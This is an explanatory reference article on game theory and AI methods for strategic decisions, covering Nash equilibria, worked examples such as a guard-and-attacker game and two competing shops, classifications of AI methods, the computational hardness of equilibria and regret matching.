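# Strategic decision-making with AI: game-theoretic and agent-based methods, and how AI agents behave as players

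## What makes a decision strategic, and how does game theory describe it?

A decision is strategic when its result depends on what other parties choose as well as on what the decision-maker chooses. Firms setting prices, generals, poker players and negotiators all face such decisions. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists, biologists and military planners have used it since. Researchers now write artificial intelligence (AI) programs that work out how to play a game well. People also increasingly let AI programs make strategic decisions, so a program becomes one of the parties whose choices the others must anticipate.

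A decision is strategic when its outcome depends on the choices of others who are also trying to anticipate what you will do. Carrying an umbrella is not a strategic decision, because it depends only on the chance of rain and how much you dislike getting wet, and your choice doesn't affect the weather. A café owner thinking of cutting the price of coffee can use past sales to estimate how many customers a lower price would bring in, but the estimate holds only if the café across the street keeps its own price the same, and its owner is making a similar calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges, of which one is safe, one lies under falling rocks and one is full of cobras. If nobody is in pursuit, the fugitive can compare the risks and pick the safest bridge. If a hunter is waiting on the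 far bank, any good reason for the fugitive to pick a particular bridge is also a reason for the hunter to wait there.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A *player* is any party whose choices affect the result, such as a person, a firm, a state or a program. The theory assumes little about a player's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists want it to cover bears and bees as well as people, and this breadth is useful when the player is software. A *payoff* is a number for how good a result is for one player. It need not measure money or self-interest, since a player who cares about others can have a payoff that rises with theirs. A *strategy* is a full plan for what a player does in every situation it may face, including those it expects never to meet. "Charge four dollars, and match any cut the rival makes" is a strategy for the café owner, while charging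 four dollars today is only an action. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with set probabilities and compares results by their average payoffs.

A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player most against given strategies of the others. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. If $u_i$ stands for player $i$'s average payoff, $s_i^*$ for its equilibrium strategy and $s_{-i}^*$ for everybody else's, the condition is

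$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$. Nobody gains by changing alone. Two or more players changing together might well gain, and the definition is silent on whether the result is good for anyone.

John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions for each has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise. His argument matches each set of strategies, one for each player, with the sets of best responses to it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set of strategies is a best response to itself and is therefore an equilibrium. The proof doesn't give a practical method for finding that set, and computer scientists have been looking for one ever since.

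### A zero-sum game: the guard and the attacker

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose a guard can protect one of two targets, A or B, and an attacker chooses one to hit without knowing where the guard is. The attacker gains 4 from hitting an unguarded A, 1 from hitting an unguarded B, and 0 from hitting a guarded target. Each number below is the attacker's gain and the guard's loss.

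| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard B | 4 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker goes to B. The guard then does better by moving to B, so the attacker switches to A, and so on. In equilibrium, both must therefore randomise, and solving the game means finding the probability with which each chooses A or B.

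Let $p$ be the probability that the guard protects A. An attack succeeds when the guard is at the other target, so attacking A brings $4(1-p)$ on average and attacking B brings $p$. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the guard wants to make the larger one as small as possible. It is smallest when the two are equal, and solving $4(1-p) = p$ gives $p = 0.8$. The guard should therefore protect A 80% of the time, and either attack then brings 0.8 on average.

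Now let $q$ be the probability that the attacker hits A. A guard at A loses only to attacks on B, an average of $1-q$, and a guard at B loses an average of $4q$. These are equal at $q = 0.2$, where the guard again loses 0.8. With these probabilities, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and 0.8 is the *value* of the game. Whatever the other player does, the guard can keep the average loss to at most 0.8 and the attacker can make it at least 0.8.

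The attacker goes for the richer target, A, only one time in five because attacking it more often would give the guard a reason to stay at A permanently, and the attacker's average gain would then fall below 0.8. Each player's odds depend on the other player's incentives.

Most guards, human or programmed, will not play the exact equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off they are. In a two-player zero-sum game, the *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against it than against equilibrium play. If a guard protects each target half the time, the attacker's best response is to hit A every time, for an average of 2, so the exploitability is $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$. A guard who never leaves A loses 1 each time to an attacker who goes to B, so this fully predictable strategy has an exploitability of 0.2, lower than that of splitting time evenly.

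Papers define exploitability differently, so comparing their figures requires some care. The definition used here matches the one that *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives for two-player zero-sum games. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average amount that each player could gain by switching to a best response. If the guard splits evenly and the attacker keeps to the equilibrium odds, the attacker could gain 1.2 by switching and the guard nothing, so the average is 0.6.

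Security services have used this kind of reasoning. The 2022 survey describes ARMOR, which from 2007 randomly scheduled checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport, and PROTECT, which the United States Coast Guard uses to assign patrols in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. Both treat the guard as a leader who commits to a pattern before the attacker chooses. In the small game above, committing first does not hurt the guard, because an attacker who knows the 80–20 odds still averages 0.8 as long as the guard's position on the day stays secret.

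### Game trees and hidden information

A table suits a game in which each player chooses once, without knowing the others' choices. When players move in sequence, game theorists draw a *game tree*. Each branching point is a player's choice, each branch is an action, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. If all players can see everything that has happened, and the game must end, they can solve it by *backward induction*. The analyst starts at the final choices, works out what the player there would pick, replaces that choice with the resulting payoffs, and moves back one step. The economists Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff, in Econlib's entry on game theory, summarise the principle as "look ahead and reason back". Backward induction can completely solve noughts and crosses. Chess is also finite, but its tree is far too large to work through even with computers, so players look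 some moves ahead and judge the resulting position.

*Hidden information* means facts that one player knows and another does not, such as the cards in a hand. On the tree, the analyst groups the points that a player cannot tell apart into an *information set*. A strategy must prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities for each action, at every point in the set. The guard-and-attacker game can be drawn this way, with the guard moving first and the attacker's two points, one for each place the guard might be, in a single information set. If the attacker can see the guard, that set splits in two and backward induction applies. The attacker always hits the unguarded target, so the guard stands at A and loses 1, which is 0.2 more than the average loss when the guard's position is secret.

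Poker shows why hidden information makes a game much harder to solve. When an opponent bets, a player cannot tell a strong hand from a bluff, so the best reply depends on how often the opponent bets with each. Those frequencies depend in turn on how the player usually replies. The game therefore cannot be solved by working backwards from the last decision, because the best choice there depends on how both players act elsewhere in the game.

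### The prisoner's dilemma

Every game that is not zero-sum is *general-sum*: the players' interests may conflict in part and coincide in part. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects separately, and each may stay silent, which helps the other, or confess and incriminate the other. The usual names for these actions are *cooperate* and *defect*. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, and the row player's payoff first, the game is:

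| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is better either way, so when the two meet only once, both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Letting the prisoners talk first would not change this, because each would still earn more by breaking a promise to stay silent, and nothing in the game enforces the promise.

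When a game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Whether this helps sustain cooperation depends on whether the players know when the game ends. If they know it lasts exactly 100 rounds, both defect in round 100 because there are no later rounds in which the other can respond. In round 99, both know that the other will defect in round 100 whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate and defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players defect from the start.

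The logic is valid, but it rests on strong assumptions. When the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play 100 rounds in early 1950, the pair did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that people in long games of fixed length mostly behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. The logic requires each player to expect the other to defect next even after 98 rounds of unbroken cooperation, which is a demanding assumption. A little doubt about the opponent's strategy can also change the outcome. The economist David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks the other might be following *tit for tat*, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's previous move, this belief allows equilibria in which both players defect only near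 the end.

With no known last round, the argument has nowhere to begin. Let $\delta$ (delta) be what the next round is worth relative to this one. It can stand for impatience or for the probability that there will be a next round; the mathematics is nearly the same. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Someone facing this threat who defects now gains 2 at once, taking 5 instead of 3, and then loses 2 in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3. Those later losses add up to $2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = 2\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation holds if they are at least as large as the gain:

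$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

So the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation when the next round is worth at least half as much as this one. The threat is believable because once both players are defecting for good, neither can do better by cooperating alone. In general, the threshold is $g/(1+g)$, where $g$ is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Here both quantities are 2, so $g = 1$ and the threshold is $1/2$.

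People respond only partly to this threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. By the seventh repeated game, when participants had some experience, 14% cooperated in the first round if $\delta$ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Above the threshold, 49% did, so about half still defected when they could have sustained cooperation.

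### Why several equilibria are a problem

Those defectors were not necessarily making a mistake, because the best response to someone who always defects is to defect. Constant defection by both players is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, however much they value the future. Under the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can have an equilibrium in which they cooperate all of the time, none of it, or any fraction in between. An analyst who knows the payoffs exactly may therefore still be unable to predict what the players will do.

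The same difficulty arises in games played only once. In a game called Hi-lo, two players each pick one of two options and get 10 each if both pick the first, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria. Sensible players would surely pick the first option, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't rule out the second. In the *stag hunt*, the sensible choice is less clear. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who tries it alone gets 0, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare. Both do better if they hunt stag together, but a hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare.

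Theorists have turned these intuitions into two rules for choosing an equilibrium. One selects the equilibrium that is best for all players, and the other selects the one that is safest when the other player's choice is uncertain. The rules can select different equilibria, as they do in the stag hunt, and neither follows from the players' rationality. The safety rule also requires a higher $\delta$ for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to use permanent punishment or constant defection should cooperate only if $\delta$ is at least 0.6, compared with the 0.5 that equilibrium requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that only 56% of experienced participants cooperated in the first round, even where cooperation met this stricter condition.

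Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. Nash pointed out that each player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium of such a game, which need not be true of other games. A guard can play any equilibrium strategy and be sure of losing no more than 0.8 on average, without knowing which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. A Hi-lo player has no such guarantee, because the first option belongs to one equilibrium and earns nothing if the partner is playing the other. A program that can find an equilibrium therefore has a strategy with a guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game it also has to predict or influence which equilibrium the other players expect.

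### Programs as players

Many game-playing programs learn their strategies through *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Researchers call the resulting strategy a *policy*. If the reward is the game's payoff and the opponents' strategies stay fixed, the policy approximates a best response to them.

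A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a *language-model agent* is a language model that is given a goal and chooses actions, often with tools and memory. AlphaEvolve, the system that Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used, has a language model rewrite the code of equilibrium-finding algorithms, tests each version on small games such as simplified poker, and favours versions with low exploitability when choosing which to change further. Language-model agents can also play games themselves, given the rules and a goal in ordinary language, without training on that particular game.

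## What kinds of AI method are there, and how do they differ?

An equilibrium solver, a program that learns by trial and error, and a language model given the rules in plain English can all choose a price or a poker bet, but they need different things to start from and fail in different ways. Researchers have published several classifications of these methods, which are hard to compare because each sorts something different: how an organisation sees its problem, the algorithm, the form of the game, or the design of a language-model agent.

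### What the published classifications sort

In *Strategic Decisions*, Wu, Ramamohanarao and colleagues (2022) classify *decision frames*, the ways an organisation can look at a decision. They divide six bases (content, context, space, time, value and emotion) into three categories each, and each category into three frames, which gives 18 categories and 54 frames. Value, for instance, includes utility, and utility includes prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses. By "strategic" they mean weighty, long-term and often irreversible, so buying a house can count even if there is no rival. They mention competitors only in passing. They eventually want a machine to find which frames matter most, given a desired outcome and some data, but they leave that to future work, along with the problem of measuring a frame such as emotion. For now the scheme is a checklist that may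 help people notice what a payoff table omits, but it doesn't help them choose an algorithm.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making*, sort algorithms into five types: hand-written rules (mostly *fuzzy logic*, which works with graded terms such as "fairly close"), game theory, evolutionary algorithms (which mutate and recombine the strategies that do best), multi-agent reinforcement learning, and language models. They favour the last two because, they argue, the others rely on strategies and assumptions fixed in advance and so adapt badly when conditions change. But the types can be combined. Game theory defines what counts as a solution, and reinforcement learning is one way of looking for it. One of the survey's own examples of a rule-based method, a traffic-light controller, uses fuzzy logic, reinforcement learning and game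 theory together.

Jin and colleagues also distinguish agents that cooperate fully, compete fully, do some of both, or simply pursue their own interests, but they set this distinction aside as not their main concern. It matters a great deal for choosing a method, because the guarantee of an equilibrium strategy depends on which of these kinds of agent are involved. They treat simulators as places to train and test agents, and say little about using them to analyse a decision.

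In their 2022 survey of adversarial games, Li and colleagues classify games by form. They cover zero-sum games written as tables or trees, leader-and-follower games such as airport security, and *differential games*, in which the situation changes continuously while both players steer it, as when one aircraft chases another. They compare these by number of players, order of moves, information and timing. The classification is precise, but it helps only after someone has formulated the situation as a game. Li and colleagues say they leave out several other forms, including evolutionary games and Bayesian games, in which players are unsure of such things as one another's payoffs.

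Surveys of language-model agents mostly classify research by type of game and by how the agent is built. *LLM as a Mastermind* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) groups the settings into simulated societies, simulated economies, textbook games and recreational games. It divides methods into four overlapping kinds: better prompts, added modules such as memory, explicit reasoning about what others think, and further training. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) separates games in which talk is central, such as negotiation, from games in which it is not, such as poker. It then divides the agent into preferences, beliefs and reasoning.

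Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, classify methods by the parts of a game: players, strategies, payoffs and information. They omit equilibrium because they regard it as a consequence of these four. In the stag hunt, however, all four are known and the hunters may still end up at either equilibrium.

All these surveys are about language models, so they are little help in deciding whether to use one at all. In *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier surveys for treating games mainly as tests for language models, and describe other uses for the models, such as standing in for human subjects in experiments.

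### A classification by need and by role

The classification below groups methods by what a decision-maker must supply before the method can start and what role the AI then has, since decision-makers need to know both. It is this reference's own synthesis and is not taken from any of the surveys.

AI methods differ in what they need to work from. Some need a *written-down game*, which specifies every player, action, payoff and piece of hidden information. Some need a *fast simulator*, a program that plays out the situation quickly enough for a learner to try it thousands or millions of times. Others need a *simulation of many agents*, or *agent-based model*, in which separate agents follow their own rules and a researcher observes the overall result. Others need only a *description in words*.

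An AI can be an analyst or adviser that works out what is likely to happen or recommends an action. It can also be a player that takes actions itself. Or it can choose or test the rules under which others play, which economists call *mechanism design*.

| What the method needs | Analyst or adviser | Player | Setter of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-down game | ARMOR, PROTECT (security patrols) | Cepheus, Libratus (poker) | Programs that compute auction rules |
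| Fast simulator | Chess engines, when people prepare with them | AlphaZero (chess, Go, shogi) | The AI Economist (taxes in a simulated economy) |
| Simulation of many agents | Study of the 2003 Trading Agent Competition | Trading strategy bred by genetic search | Comparison of two auction designs |
| Description in words | WarAgent (historical wars) | Suspicion-Agent (poker) | Language model that adds rules for other models |

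The categories overlap. A chess engine's category depends on whether its user plays against it or asks it for advice. WarAgent has language models act out conflicts such as the World Wars, so it is both a language-model method and a simulation of many agents.

The right-hand column covers research rather than systems in daily use. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists automated design, in which a program computes the rules, among the field's main developments since 2006. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025), one language model reads what the players have seen and said. It can then add a rule to every player's instructions or change how many rounds of messages they exchange, but it cannot change their payoffs. Its designers call the approach bare-bones.

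### Two shops, four methods

Suppose two shops sell the same loaf, which costs $2 to make. Each charges $5 or $4, and 100 customers buy one loaf a week. At equal prices the shops share the customers evenly, and if one is cheaper it gets 80 of them. As a written-down game, with weekly profits in dollars and the row shop's first, this is:

| | Charge $5 | Charge $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $5 | 150, 150 | 60, 160 |
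| Charge $4 | 160, 60 | 100, 100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shops set prices only once, both charge $4. If they set prices every week with no known end, the threat of a permanent price war can keep both at $5, provided they value next week's profit at least a sixth as much as this week's. That threshold comes from the formula $g/(1+g)$, with $g = 10/50 = 0.2$.

This method produces one or more equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently, and it comes with the same guarantee the guard had. The shops have no such guarantee, because both gain from high prices. Li and colleagues note that with three or more players, or with two whose interests partly coincide, even approximating an equilibrium is computationally hard in general. A four-cell table is easy to solve, but real problems grow quickly. In one road-security problem, the attacker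 has around $10^{18}$ options.

When this kind of analysis fails, the fault is usually in the model. Suppose some customers are loyal, so that the cheaper shop attracts only 70. Undercutting now earns $140, less than the $150 from staying at $5, so both charging $5 is an equilibrium even if the shops play only once. Both charging $4 is still an equilibrium too. The result therefore depends on whether the cheaper shop attracts more or fewer than 75 customers, and the modeller may have guessed how many it attracts. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, point out that outside artificial games such as chess and poker, analysts can usually write down only a heavily simplified version of a situation. They may also leave out the same kinds of feature each time they simplify.

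With a *fast simulator* of the market, two pricing programs can use reinforcement learning over thousands of simulated weeks. Each learns a policy, such as a rule for setting this week's price from last week's prices. Outside special cases, the policy comes with no guarantee. Each program's rival is also changing as it learns, and a policy that does well against its training partner may do badly against a shopkeeper who behaves differently. Errors in the simulator also affect the policy. If the simulated customers notice every price cut and the real ones don't, the program will cut prices too often.

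A *simulation of many agents* models the customers in detail. A thousand simulated shoppers differ in how far they will walk and how closely they watch prices, while the shops follow rules such as "match the rival" or "stay ten cents below". The output is a range of overall results, such as average prices and the frequency of price wars. Wellman and colleagues consider such models too flexible on their own, because different assumptions about behaviour can produce so many different outcomes. To address this, they run each combination of rules many times, use the results to estimate a payoff table (an *empirical game*) and look for an equilibrium in it.

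That equilibrium can mislead because the simulator may be wrong, the best rule may be one that nobody tested, and the estimated payoffs contain sampling error. Even so, one study used such a table to help explain why the 2003 Trading Agent Competition, a contest between trading programs, was prone to ruinous price cutting.

Finally, the shopkeeper could give a language model a *description in words*: the rival is stubborn, its lease ends in March, and a school is about to open nearby. The other methods cannot use these facts until somebody turns them into numbers or rules. The model gives advice with reasons, or sets a price if it acts for the shop, but neither comes with a guarantee. Feng and colleagues identify two recurring problems in the research. Answers change with the wording of the prompt, and the training text may already contain the classic games, so a good score may reflect memory.

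*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) isolates the effect of wording in simulated auctions between three language-model bidders. The researchers change only the explanation of the rules, and keep the payment rules and the way they draw the bidders' values fixed. Older results in this area may not apply to current agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), studies of strategic behaviour have typically used plain models with a scripted prompt and without tools or added reasoning.

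The AI's role is chosen separately from the method. A learned pricing policy is an adviser if it suggests a price for the shopkeeper to consider each morning, and a player if it changes the price itself. If both shops sell through the same delivery app, the app's owner could use any of the four methods to choose a rule, such as a limit of one price change a day.

### Combining the families

Many systems combine methods from more than one family. Cicero joined a language model to a strategic planner to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and ranked in the top 10% of participants in online games. Sun and colleagues describe a simpler combination by Mensfelt and colleagues (2024), in which a language model translates a description into a formal game language and a separate solver analyses the result. Using both made sense because language models of that period, such as GPT-4,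 often chose badly even in games with two players and two options each, and solvers accept only formal input.

For the shops, the language model would turn the owner's account into the profit table, and the solver would find the equilibria. Any guarantee covers the solver's results for that table, not the model's translation of the account. If the model writes 70 customers where the owner's account implied 80, the solver will correctly solve a game that doesn't match the account. The owner can check the table's four cells in a minute, more easily than a page of fluent argument, but nobody can check a large game tree that way.

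### What to ask before choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether anyone will respond to the decision. A small shop among hundreds can often treat the market price as given, and then an ordinary sales forecast is enough.

If others will respond to your decision, it helps to write down, even roughly, who chooses, what their options are, what they know, and what each player gets from each outcome. If this game fits on a page, you can solve it and then vary the doubtful numbers one at a time. If the answer changes, as the shops' did at 75 customers, finding out the true number will probably help more than a better algorithm.

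If there are more than two parties, or if their interests are not strictly opposed, finding an equilibrium is not enough. The user also needs evidence about how these particular people or programs behave.

If the game is too large to write out, the choice of method depends on whether a program could play it out and how long each run would take. A simulation that takes a millisecond can train a learner, while one that takes an hour may only be able to fill in a small payoff table. In both cases, it matters whether anyone has compared the simulator with real records. If the important facts are a rival's temper or an expiring lease, a language model may be the only method that can use them directly. Its advice can be tested by giving it the same case several times in different words and with the parties' names swapped, and advice that changes is a reason for distrust.

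How much checking a method needs depends on the AI's role. An adviser's mistake may do little harm if a competent person reads the advice before acting. A player may act before anyone checks, and rivals can probe it for weaknesses, so a good average score against past opponents is not a sufficient test. A rule-setter's mistakes affect everyone under the rules, including people who had no say in whether to use the AI.

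## How does a program compute an equilibrium?

Programs can solve two-player zero-sum games quickly with a standard method called linear programming. For most other games, nobody knows a fast method, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists.

### Linear programming

A *linear program* asks for the smallest or largest possible value of a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. The guard's problem from the first section has this form. The unknowns are the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of protecting each target, and a cap $v$ on the guard's average loss:

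$$\text{minimise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad 4p_B \le v,\quad p_A \le v,\quad p_A + p_B = 1,\quad p_A, p_B \ge 0.$$

The first limit covers an attack on A and the second an attack on B. The guard needs no limit for an attacker who mixes the two, because mixing never earns the attacker more than the better of the two attacks. A solver returns $p_A = 0.8$ and $v = 0.8$, as before. A game with 1,000 targets would have 1,000 limits, which is still a routine problem for a computer.

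A matching linear program computes the highest average gain the attacker can guarantee. A theorem about linear programs shows that this gain equals the lowest cap the guard can put on the attacker's average gain, so the two solutions together form an equilibrium.

In a game tree, a strategy specifies what to do at every information set, so a player with two actions at each of 20 information sets has more than a million strategies, and a payoff table would need a row for each. The *sequence form* avoids the table by solving for the probabilities of a player's sequences of actions, such as "check, then call". *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits the game theorist Bernhard von Stengel with developing the sequence form for computation in 1996. For two-player zero-sum games in which neither player forgets what it once knew, it gives a linear program that grows only in proportion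 to the tree. The tree can still be enormous, as it is in poker.

### Why general-sum games are harder

The guard can plan for the worst case because the attacker wants the guard to lose. A shop's rival wants profit, whether or not the shop loses, so planning for the worst case solves the wrong problem. The program must instead find two strategies that are each a best response to the other. Given the set of actions each player uses with positive probability, linear programming can find the probabilities. But those sets aren't known in advance, and with 20 actions per player there are about a trillion possible pairs of sets. Better algorithms skip most of them, though the known ones still take impractically long on some games.

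Theorists describe the difficulty with a class of search problems called PPAD. A computer can translate each of these problems into finding a dead end in a vast network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and one street out. A driver starts at a junction with a street out and none in. The driver can never return to a junction already passed, so the route must end somewhere. But the network may have more junctions than anyone could visit, and no one knows a general shortcut. Nash's theorem relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and Plus' *Elusive equilibria* reports that nobody knows an efficient way to find Brouwer's fixed points either.

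In the 2000s, two teams of computer scientists (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou; Chen, Deng and Teng) proved that finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even with two players, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast method for finding the dead end in every such network. "Fast" here means in *polynomial time*, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table.

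This result still stands, although AI systems settled many old problems in 2026. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (November 2026), for example, takes PPAD-completeness as its starting point. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that zero-sum games between two teams of two are as hard to solve as general-sum games. Strictly opposed sides therefore make a game easy to solve only if each side is a single player.

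### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A program might accept an *$\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. Theorists measure this gain after rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

One simple method always achieves an error $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.5 in a two-player game. It starts with any action for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The second player keeps its response, and the first player mixes its two actions equally. Each player then plays a best response at least half the time, so neither can gain more than half the payoff range by switching. In the two-shop example, weekly profits run from $60 to $160. If the first shop starts at $5, the second's best response is $4, and the first's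 best response to that is also $4. The first shop therefore charges $5 half the time and $4 the other half. It averages $80 but could earn $100 by always charging $4, so the error is $20 out of a range of $100, or 0.2.

Later methods lowered the worst case to 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years, and then to 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.30954. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof of the guarantee.

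That is a real advance on an old problem, but 0.31 is a loose standard for making decisions. If both shops charge $5, either can gain only $10 by undercutting, so these prices are a 0.1-approximate equilibrium. A program with a tolerance of 0.31 could report them as an answer, even though each shop would do better in a single round by undercutting.

For much smaller errors, the best known general method is an exhaustive search. With $N$ actions per player, there is always an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ actions, so a program can try all sets of actions this small. The running time is roughly $N^{(\log N)/\varepsilon^2}$. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 actions and an error of 0.1 give an exponent of nearly 700, which makes the search impractical for a game of that size.

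*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) showed that no method can do substantially better for small enough fixed errors, assuming that finding the dead end in a PPAD network takes nearly exponential time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended this to errors that shrink as the game grows. Golowich used GPT-5.6 Sol to obtain the result, which also relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture that OpenAI has since proved.

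In October 2026 OpenAI also refuted a close relative of Rubinstein's assumption, the *exponential-time hypothesis*. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, needs time exponential in its number of variables, and many hardness results depended on it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) calls the hypothesis "toast". The PPAD version survives for now. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the new algorithms save only a modest factor in the exponent, which the PPAD assumption already allows for. They use that assumption to show that approximating an equilibrium gets harder with more players. For any error smaller than the full payoff range, there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximate equilibrium within that error.

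In a *correlated equilibrium*, which is easier to compute, a coordinator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part, and nobody gains by disobeying. Traffic lights work this way. Li and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that programs can compute such equilibria efficiently in any game written as a table. But the players need a coordinator they trust or some other shared signal, and rival firms or armies often have neither.

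### Regret matching

Large games call for methods that improve gradually instead of solving everything at once. Many of them use *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned by always taking some other action. In *regret matching*, a player repeats the game many times and keeps a running total $R^t(a)$ of its regret for each action $a$ after $t$ rounds. It then chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret:

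$$\sigma^{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^t(a), 0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R^t(a'), 0)}.$$

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them evenly.

Suppose the guard and the attacker both start at 50/50 and use average payoffs to calculate regret. In round 1, the attacker averages 1.25. Always hitting A would have earned 2 and always hitting B would have earned 0.5, so its regrets are 0.75 for A and −0.75 for B. The guard loses 1.25 on average. It would have lost 0.5 by always guarding A and 2 by always guarding B, so its regrets are the same as the attacker's. Both players therefore switch entirely to A.

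In round 2 the guard catches every attack. The attacker gains nothing and would have gained 1 at B, so its totals become 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and it next plays A with probability $0.75/(0.75+0.25) = 0.75$. The first five rounds look like this:

| Round | Guard protects A | Attacker hits A | Guard's total regret after the round (A, B) | Attacker's total regret after the round (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
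| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.75, −0.75 | 0.75, −0.75 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.75, −4.75 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 3 | 100% | 75% | 0.75, −7.50 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 0.75, −8.17 | −0.17, 1.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0.75, −7.17 | −1.17, 1.33 |

By round 5 the attacker always hits B and the guard always stands at A. The guard doesn't begin to move until round 14, because protecting B would have given it such a poor payoff in the early rounds that the regret for B has to climb back from −8.17. The guard then overshoots towards B, the attacker returns to A, and the cycle continues. The current strategies are not guaranteed to settle at the equilibrium.

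The players' average strategies are closer to equilibrium than the strategies they used in round 13. Over the first 13 rounds, the guard protected A 96% of the time and the attacker hit A 20% of the time. A best-responding attacker would gain 0.96 against the guard's average strategy, and the attacker's average strategy gains at least 0.79 against any guard, so the gap is 0.17. For the round 13 strategies the gap is 1, because an attacker can gain 1 against a guard who always protects A, and a guard who knows that B is the target loses nothing.

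The reason is a short piece of bookkeeping. A fixed action earns the same total against the opponent's actual sequence of play as it would against the opponent's average strategy repeated every round. If the attacker's highest regret after $T$ rounds is $R_{\text{att}}$, its actual total was therefore $R_{\text{att}}$ less than a best response to the guard's average would have earned. The same holds for the guard. In a zero-sum game the attacker's actual gains and the guard's actual losses cancel, which leaves

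$$\text{gap between the averages} = \frac{R_{\text{att}} + R_{\text{guard}}}{T}.$$

After 13 rounds this is $(1.33 + 0.83)/13 = 0.17$. Regret matching keeps total regret from growing faster than the square root of $T$, so the gap must shrink towards zero in the long run. It doesn't shrink at every step, and by round 26 the overshooting has pushed it back up to 0.37.

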